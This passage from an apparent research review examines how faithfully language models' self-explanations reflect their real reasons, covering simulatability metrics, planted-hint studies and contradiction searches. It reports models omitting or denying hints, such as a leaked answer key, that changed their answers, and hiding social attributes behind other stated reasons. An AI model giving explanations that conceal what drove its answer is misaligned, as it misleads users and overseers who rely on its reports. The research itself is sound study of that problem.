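D(F) = (1/|Z|) · Σ 1[F(e₁) > F(e₂)],

where F is the metric, Z is the set of pairs, e₁ is the faithful explanation in a pair, e₂ is the unfaithful one, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They took 0.5 as the score of a random guess.

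Besides fact-checking, they used three tasks: completing analogies about cities and countries, counting the objects of a given type in a list, and answering multi-step questions. They compared CC-SHAP, the counterfactual test with random words, and simulatability, measured here as how much better another model predicts the answer when it reads the explanation. They also included four metrics for explanations that come before the answer, which measure how the model's confidence changes when the explanation is edited. Early Answering cuts the explanation short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords it. Each cell gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

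| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, label-first | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual test | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
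| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation-first | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric. It scored slightly above 0.5 in all eight cases, but the difference was significant in only five. Filler Tokens did very well on fact-checking with Qwen and much worse than guessing with Gemma. On the multi-step questions, no metric did significantly better than guessing.

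The counterfactual test's zeros mostly reflect the formula, which counts a tie as a failure. The test has only two possible results. For the main results, Zaman and Srivastava prepared the explanations in advance, so neither explanation in a pair is likely to contain a randomly chosen word, and both get the same result. If a tie counted as half a success, a metric that always tied would score 0.5. The test could not tell the explanations apart, but it did not favour the unfaithful ones.

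Ties also weaken Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion that continuous scores are more diagnostic than yes-or-no verdicts. With Qwen, a yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.047 on counting, and the continuous version scored 0.432. Since continuous scores rarely tie, a score of 0.432 means that the metric put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one, so the gain came from breaking ties rather than from recognising faithful explanations. The comparison did not include CCT, which is a single correlation over many inputs and so cannot score one explanation against another.

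### Are the edits reliable?

All of this assumes that the edited models reason as intended. Zaman and Srivastava checked by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should usually have the lower perplexity. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less often for counting and the multi-step questions. For the analogies, it did less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.898 and 0.939 with Gemma come from the analogy task, so they are not good evidence that the method works.

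Even a good result on this check may not show that the model used the new facts to answer. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating those facts in the prompt, so a model can find "Rihanna is a researcher" predictable simply because it has just read it. In fact-checking, the edit should at least change the answer from "Yes" to "No". In the other three tasks, the correct answer stays the same by design, so a model that ignored the edit would still answer correctly.

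Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which changes facts in a model's weights. They report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the scores from the two methods and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But simulatability and the counterfactual test score near zero with both methods, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Without those two metrics, the fact-checking correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.4. With MEMIT, the fact-checking score fell from 0.824 to 0.459 for Filler Tokens and from 0.752 to 0.484 for Early Answering. Either the weight edits were less successful, or these two metrics had done well only because the new fact was in the prompt. The highest fact-checking score with MEMIT was 0.541, for CC-SHAP on label-first explanations.

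## Does the explanation help predict what the model will do on similar inputs?

Word-insertion tests check whether an explanation mentions one particular influence on a prediction. A broader test is whether someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's behaviour better than someone who has not. A faithful explanation describes how the model decides, so it should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, justifies this test on the practical grounds that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

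### Explanations that give the answer away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to free-text explanations in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their observer, or simulator, was a T5 model trained to predict another model's labels. During training it sometimes received only the input or only the explanation, so that it could later predict labels from either one alone.

The simulator's accuracy is a poor measure of explanation quality because it can be high when the label is easy to guess from the input or when the explanation reveals the label. Even good explanations normally leak the label. The simulator could recover it from the human explanation alone for about 85% of CoS-E examples and 97% of e-SNLI examples.

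Hase and colleagues therefore measured the gain over the input alone, separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't. Let 1[ŷ | x, e] be 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's label ŷ from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict ŷ from *e* alone. For each group *g*, with *n*_g examples,

LAS_g = (1/n_g) · Σ (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]),

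and the leakage-adjusted simulatability is the plain average of the two groups,

LAS = ½ · (LAS_leaking + LAS_non-leaking).

Here is a made-up example with 100 explanations:

| Group | Explanations | Correct from the input | Correct with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 92 | 0.18 |

Without the adjustment, the explanations appear to help a lot, with a gain of 0.18. But LAS is only ½ · (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075, because the explanations that don't reveal the label make the simulator worse.

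The same thing happened with real explanations:

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI: simulator accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: simulator accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| One model, explaining a given label | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| One model, explaining without the label | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |
| Pipeline, one explanation per input | 93.87 | 0.55 | 82.21 | 3.76 |
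| Pipeline, one explanation per possible label | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |

On CoS-E, the explanations with the highest simulator accuracy had a negative LAS. Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from one to five. LAS was unrelated to the ratings, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label.

Weighting the two groups equally is also a weakness. When 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. In e-SNLI's test set, that 3% is about 300 examples, which helps explain why two of the models have margins of error of more than four points on that dataset.

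### Predicting answers to new questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided most leakage by having the observer predict the model's answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the observer about the model, even though that answer is correct.

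They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. For each explanation, the same two models wrote ten related questions. Human annotators decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each new question, and the researchers dropped questions for which it implied none. They then scored the rest in two ways:

- *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the model gives the answer that the annotators expected.
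- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions. "Humans do not consume meat" applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

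Precision on StrategyQA was about 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 it was 81.1% when the explanation came first and 83.9% when the answer came first. On a second task, choosing which reply to an online post people preferred, precision was 85% to 93%, but GPT-4 replaced the annotators. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had rejected. Precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure detects explanations that argue for the wrong answer.

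Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility (a rank correlation of 0.021). Among four explanations of the same answerable question, the more convincing ones were hardly any more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Noise may account for part of this. Annotators could derive an expected answer for only 59% of the StrategyQA questions, so each precision score rests on about six questions, and noise in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero. Chen and colleagues point out that annotators agreed moderately on plausibility, with a correlation of 0.376, but that does not make the precision scores less noisy. The result is still a reason not to choose explanations by how convincing people find them.

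Precision also has no baseline. An observer who knows the model's first answer can often guess the next one without an explanation, so readers can't tell from a precision of 80% how much the explanation contributed.

### Tests that run out of failures

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added the baseline and applied the test to much newer models. It was partly a response to a problem with other tests of faithfulness, many of which depend on a model making mistakes. For example, researchers may plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint's influence. If a better model ignores the hint, researchers can't use the test to determine whether its explanations are faithful, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem.

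Word insertion has a similar problem. Siegel and colleagues found that it rarely changed a large model's prediction on ComVE. A relevant change, such as a different blood pressure in a patient's record, should still affect even a very good model's predictions.

Mayne and colleagues took such changes from seven existing datasets. Six are tables of real or synthetic records, from which a model predicts heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee departures, income over $50,000, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The researchers turned each row into a short description and paired it with another row that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars, and each of its pairs arranges the same kinds of people into different groups. Each dataset contributed 1,000 pairs.

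For each pair, the model under test answered and explained the first question. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second question, once with the explanation and once without. In both cases they could see the first question and the model's answer to it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain,

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without),

where Acc is the predictors' average accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. In other words, the explanations remove 27% of the errors. A negative score means that they add errors.

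### Results for 18 models

Explanations made all 18 models easier to predict. The predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table covers ten of the models, and its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after seeing an explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
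| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. NSG rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models, but Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of all, above the 12B and 27B versions. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%) scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5. Siegel and colleagues, using word insertion, had found a steadier improvement with size. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. Longer reasoning before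 answering helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but did not help GPT-5.2.

Training may matter more. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The models' NSG was flat or falling during pretraining and mostly rose during the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Explanations also raised the predictors' accuracy more when the model reported high confidence (11.9 points) than when it reported low confidence (4.5 points), even though its high-confidence answers were correct less often.

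The averages cover tasks with very different results. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made prediction worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG there was −30.4%.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping the current course is generally better than swerving into people. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and had explained the first by appealing to a principle of not actively causing harm. A reader who believed either explanation would have expected the model to continue both times.

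In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted an income above $50,000 for a white, never-married woman who works as an executive, and explained this mainly by her occupation. It predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the income dataset, however, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, though they were 1.6 times as common when education changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that these explanations arise mostly because models have trouble describing how they use relevant features, not because they are trying to hide a social bias.

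The explanations may not have caused all the errors in the last column of the table. An explanation counts as highly misleading if five wrong predictions follow it, and some of those might have been wrong without it. Chance also plays a part, because each model answered each question only once. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from Qwen 3 32B and calculated that an observer who always knew its most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. The remaining answers, roughly 6%, differed from the most likely one, and no explanation could have predicted them reliably. For Gemma 3 27B, the figure is about 3%.

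### Does a useful explanation have to be faithful?

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model decides, though Mayne and colleagues treat an NSG of 1 as perfect faithfulness. Suppose a classifier relies only on word overlap, but its explanation for a label is that a man in a red hat is still a man. An observer who read this would correctly predict its answer for a woman in a blue coat who is singing. The observer would be wrong only on unusual pairs like those in HANS, where the stated reason and the real one lead to different labels.

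The choice of test inputs is therefore crucial. Mayne and colleagues used real records because artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. But features tend to vary together in real records, so inputs that separate two possible reasons for a prediction may be rare. HANS uses artificial sentences designed to separate such reasons. A high NSG on natural data is good evidence about how the model will behave on similar data, but weaker evidence about why it behaves that way.

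An explanation can also be faithful but useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which describe its computation completely but are unreadable to people. Similarly, GPT-5.2's explanation for one of its choices on Moral Machines was that the choice was arbitrary. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but could not help anyone predict the next choice.

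Explanations may help for a more mundane reason as well. Without them, the predictors too often expected the answer to change. When Qwen 3 32B acted as the predictor, it wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations lowered this to 20.4%. Its overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If *s* is the share of pairs on which the answer stayed the same, and *d* the change in accuracy on the other pairs, then

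11.9 = 18.4 · s + d · (1 − s).

If *s* is above about 65%, *d* is negative. The explanations would then have made this predictor worse at spotting real changes, and the whole gain would have come from predicting fewer changes. A share that high is plausible when only one or two features differ. Almost any argument for the first answer might lead the predictor to predict fewer changes, whether or not it describes the model's reasons.

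*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the opposite habit in its observers, who tended to repeat the model's original answer but did so less when given explanations. Explanations can therefore correct an observer in either direction.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, an NSG of about 23%. Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 34%. NSG should persist as the models being explained improve, but it may shrink as predictors improve, because strong predictors need explanations less.

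### Explanations from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any reasonable explanation would help as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the top three models from each family, and the predictors also came from other families. The table gives NSG in per cent and the difference in percentage points.

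| Family being predicted | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behaviour more than an outside model's explanations did, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside explanations still gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, although the outside models had no access to the model being predicted. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself.

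The remaining difference is real and can matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in sales would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had been there for less than two years, while Claude's emphasised her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. For a similar employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

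Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about its own decision that an outsider lacks. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5.2 generally associates short tenure with leaving, and that this association shapes both its prediction and its explanation. The explanation would then give the right reason without the model needing to observe its own decision. To test this, researchers could show the model its own answer, attribute it to someone else, and ask for an explanation. If that explanation predicted the model's behaviour equally well, general opinions about the task would be enough to account for the advantage.

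*Mind the Gap* compares models' explanations of their own classifications with human judgments and with the models' behaviour. It draws the related conclusion that highlights are a model's "guess" based on its training data. Such a guess can still be right, and the comparison with outside explainers does not distinguish good guesses from self-knowledge.

### Beyond yes-or-no questions about records

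Records like these are unusually easy to explain. Each description lists a few named features, and the prompt asked the model how they influenced its decision. The predictors saw the model's list of the most important factors as well as its explanation. The explanations were also longer than the one or two sentences typical of e-SNLI, with those from the Qwen 3 models averaging 135 words. NLI inputs have no ready-made list of features, and a small edit can change what a whole sentence means.

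The models were also not very accurate. Averaged over the six datasets with correct answers, Qwen 3 32B was right 55.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 67.2%. The models may have relied on simple rules of thumb, which are easier to put into words than the knowledge behind an accurate prediction.

A small experiment by Mayne and colleagues suggests that the results may not carry over to other kinds of text. They used BBQ, a set of short stories with multiple-choice questions that test for social stereotypes, and had a language model write the changed versions. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets. The topic may be part of the reason, since scores were similarly low on Moral Machines, which also involves social judgments. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also applies NSG to multiple-choice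 questions, so the measure does not require tables.

The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison on questions about Wikipedia passages, where the answer is a phrase from the passage or "not available". GPT-5 mini predicted how three models with seven or eight billion parameters would answer a second question about the same passage. Short explanations written after the first answer raised its exact-match accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18.4 to 24.0. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3's explanations helped predict its behaviour more than its much longer reasoning did.

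Much of the benefit in Hong and Roth's experiment may come from information about the passage. Giving GPT-5 mini Llama's reasoning raised its accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama and by 18.2 points on average when predicting the other models. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and according to the reasoning, the passage did not mention that office. This practically gives away the answer "not available", so changing the question does not always prevent leakage.

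## How can a convincing explanation hide the real reason?

Mayne and colleagues compared records that could differ in two features, so they could not always tell which feature had changed a model's answer. Researchers who plant a misleading cue in the prompt have one known influence to look for in the explanation.

### Planted cues that go unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention cues that influence their answers. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to explain and then answer questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The researchers added a cue by either reordering the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always (A), or having the user's message suggest an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer,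 accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

One of their questions was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the cue, the model explained that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. After examples whose answer was always (A), it explained that "the eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in American football or golf, and chose (A), "implausible". A reader who knew little about soccer could easily believe the second explanation.

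*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes these results to suggest that models often make false claims about their reasons. The omission alone supports only the weaker conclusion that the explanation is incomplete. The run of (A)s may have led the model to misread "the eighteen", and that misreading may have led to the answer. The explanation would then describe the last step correctly but omit its cause.

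Models sometimes make false statements about a cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in a question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers. Lack of space cannot explain such a denial.

### Do newer models acknowledge hints?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought differ from short explanations, but the result is relevant here because these models usually left out the hint even though they had plenty of room to mention it.

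Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six categories of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and a different answer without it. This happened 10,276 times for the five hints that consisted of text.

Two methods were then used to test whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, any phrase typical of the hint, such as "the professor believes", counted as acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

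| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
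| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results of the two methods differ most in the case of the professor. A model's output can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer as if the model had reached it independently. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, although a reader would not learn that the opinion determined the answer.

The models also varied widely in how often they acknowledged influential hints. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of them and Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7%. Model size explained little of this variation. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%.

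DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These higher rates therefore don't show that models have become more open since 2025, and absolute rates from different studies are hard to compare.

Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to position (A) and added no text, and models switched to that answer only 186 times. If about as many switches happen by chance with every hint, they could make up nearly three in ten of the changes after the "earlier conversation" hint, but fewer than one in ten after the professor's. The 35.5% in the table may therefore be too low, since a model would not be expected to acknowledge a hint it did not use.

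The reader of a short explanation usually sees what the model writes after its reasoning, which mentions hints much less often than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither place in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have learned about the hint in about a third of cases.

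Young found a similar gap with a keyword search and suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler reason for part of the gap may be that the prompt told models to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to explain it. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning but in none of its visible answers, as one would expect if it replied with little more than a letter. A fairer test for short explanations would ask the model to explain its choice to the user and then check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

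### Explanations that contradict each other

Nobody has to know a model's real reason to notice that it has contradicted itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2020), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for such cases in a model trained on e-SNLI:

1. The model labels a sentence pair and explains the label.
2. Simple rules produce statements that contradict the explanation, for example by adding or removing "not".
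3. A second network, trained to work backwards, reads the premise and a contradictory statement. It writes a hypothesis that might lead the first model to give that statement as its explanation.
4. The first model labels and explains the new hypothesis with the same premise. The researchers check whether its two explanations conflict.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment, with the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. For the shorter hypothesis that he is outside, it predicted contradiction, with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

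The search found contradictory explanations for 4.51% of the 9,824 test pairs. This is a minimum, because these rules and this second network may have missed other contradictions. When two explanations contradict each other, at least one must be false about the world, but both may still be faithful to the model's decisions. The model itself may be inconsistent, having treated snowboarding as an outdoor sport in one case and not in the other.

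*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) improved the search for contradictions with facts from external knowledge bases and applied it to stronger models. Models that wrote better explanations did not necessarily contradict themselves less often. The search found fewer contradictions when the models were given background knowledge. Much newer models can still state a general principle and then break it, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did when the men and women in a driving dilemma were swapped.

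### A social attribute that goes unmentioned

An explanation may leave out an influence that its reader would object to. In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people would make the better nurse. It tended to choose the woman, even after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations cited other things, such as the candidates' skills.

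A single pair of questions can mislead, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Matton and colleagues therefore define faithfulness over all the concepts in a question, such as each candidate's gender, age and skills. Another language model rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time, and the model under test answers each version repeatedly. The score for a question *x* is

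F(x) = corr(effect(c), cited(c)), taken over the concepts c in x,

where effect(c) is how far the answer probabilities move when concept *c* changes, and cited(c) is how often the explanations imply that *c* influenced the answer. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. Here are invented figures for the question about nurses:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
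|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.30 | 0% |
| Age | 0.10 | 40% |
| Skills | 0.05 | 90% |

The correlation is −0.92, so these explanations would direct a reader almost exactly away from what mattered.

This explanation presents the least important factor as the main one, which is more misleading than leaving out a minor factor. It is misleading as an account of the decision even if everything in it about the candidates' skills is true. Matton and colleagues found explanations that hid the influence of social attributes, and on medical questions they found misleading claims about which pieces of evidence had affected the answer.

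If rewriting a question to change someone's gender also alters a name, a pronoun or the tone, the measured effect includes those changes too. The method also covers only the concepts that the researchers, or the language model that helps them, listed. Such a list would probably not include the position of an answer among the options, which changed the predictions in Turpin and colleagues' experiment.

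### Must a short explanation leave things out?

A sentence or two cannot describe everything that happens in a network with billions of parameters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes explanations as simplified and possibly imprecise by nature. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object on this basis to tests with planted hints, arguing that an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

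They first reproduced the usual result with three models of three to eight billion parameters. The hint was a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, or black squares that marked an answer. At least 80% of the explanations for changed answers did not acknowledge it. They then had each model explain the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would acknowledge the hint. If *c* of *n* explanations do so,

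faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and with the other two hints extra attempts made almost no difference.

Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign that models often could mention the hint but run out of room. But the measure rises with *k* whenever any explanation mentions the hint at all. If each one did so with a probability of only 13%, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

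1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

The result shows that Gemma can acknowledge the professor, but not that the other explanations were cut short. A user who reads one explanation would still usually miss the hint.

Their other evidence is that many explanations that didn't mention the hint still affected the answer. In some settings, replacing the explanation with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of these cases. Those answers depended on the explanation, which Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness, but the explanation may not have reported the model's reasons. An argument the model invented to support the professor's answer would also pass this test if the model then relied on it.

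The language model that looked for acknowledgements was also unreliable. When it reported one, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so the overall rate may be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on explanations that contained no word from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

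The objection is strongest when the omitted influence is small or hard to put into words. It is much weaker in the professor and nurse examples. "A professor suggested this answer" is only five words long, and an explanation with a whole sentence about skills has room to mention gender. Brevity can justify leaving out a minor factor, but not leaving out the most important factor while describing a lesser one.

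### Can training or feedback reduce the omissions?

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, tried to make a model write about the words that mattered. Their method, G-TEx, first trains a T5 model to predict only labels, then uses its attention weights to find the most important input words, pairs of words or phrases. It links these in a graph and feeds the graph into a second T5 through an extra network layer. The second model learns to write a label and then an explanation.

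The table gives the share of explanations that failed the word-insertion test with random adjectives. The model was T5-large, with important single words in the graph.

| Dataset | Share of changed labels: ordinary model | Share of changed labels: G-TEx | Share of all inputs: ordinary model | Share of all inputs: G-TEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 47.7% | 33.8% | 17.7% | 11.1% |
| ComVE | 92.4% | 90.5% | 69.0% | 57.5% |
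| ECQA | 49.3% | 45.4% | 24.8% | 22.4% |

On e-SNLI the explanations mentioned the inserted word considerably more often, and with important phrases in the graph the first figure fell slightly further, to 33.3%. On ComVE, nearly all of the improvement came from the classifier changing its label less often when a word was inserted. Dividing the share of all inputs by the share of changed labels gives the proportion of inputs whose label changed, which fell from about 75% to 63%. That fall alone would have lowered the ordinary model's 69.0% to about 58.7%. A more stable classifier is useful, but when an inserted word did change the label, the explanation still left the word out nine times in ten.

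Another problem is that the important words describe how the first T5 chose its label, while the explanation accompanies a label from the second. Both models learned from the same data and will often rely on the same words, but they may not always do so. Results can also depend heavily on the model and the task. On ECQA, every version of BART-large, with or without the graph, failed for 100% of changed labels.

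Wang and Atanasova used neither the extra network nor the training. Their models, with seven or eight billion parameters, answered a question, explained the answer and then revised the explanation three times. In one version, the model criticised its own explanation in ordinary language. In the others, it received a list of the five most important input words and was told to work them in naturally. The list came from attention weights, gradients or the model's own ranking.

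| Dataset | First explanation | After three revisions with words from attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 70.7% | 50.5% |
| ECQA | 47.8% | 29.9% |
| e-SNLI | 46.0% | 27.7% |
| Average | 54.8% | 36.0% |

These figures are shares of changed labels, averaged over four models. Self-criticism alone lowered the average only to 47.6%, although it made the explanations much longer than the word lists did. Lists that the models wrote themselves lowered it to 37.2%, almost as low as lists from attention weights did. Wang and Atanasova conclude that models can identify the words behind their own answers.

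### Does a better score mean a more faithful explanation?

The word lists could lower measured unfaithfulness even if the words were chosen at random. The test checks whether the explanation contains a word inserted into the input, and the method tells the model to include five input words. If an input has 20 words, five chosen at random would include the inserted word a quarter of the time. If the model worked every such list into its explanation, average unfaithfulness would fall from 54.8% to about 41%. The actual result was 36.0%, so under these assumptions only about five percentage points of the improvement could be credited to the choice of words. Running the experiment with random lists would show how much that choice contributes.

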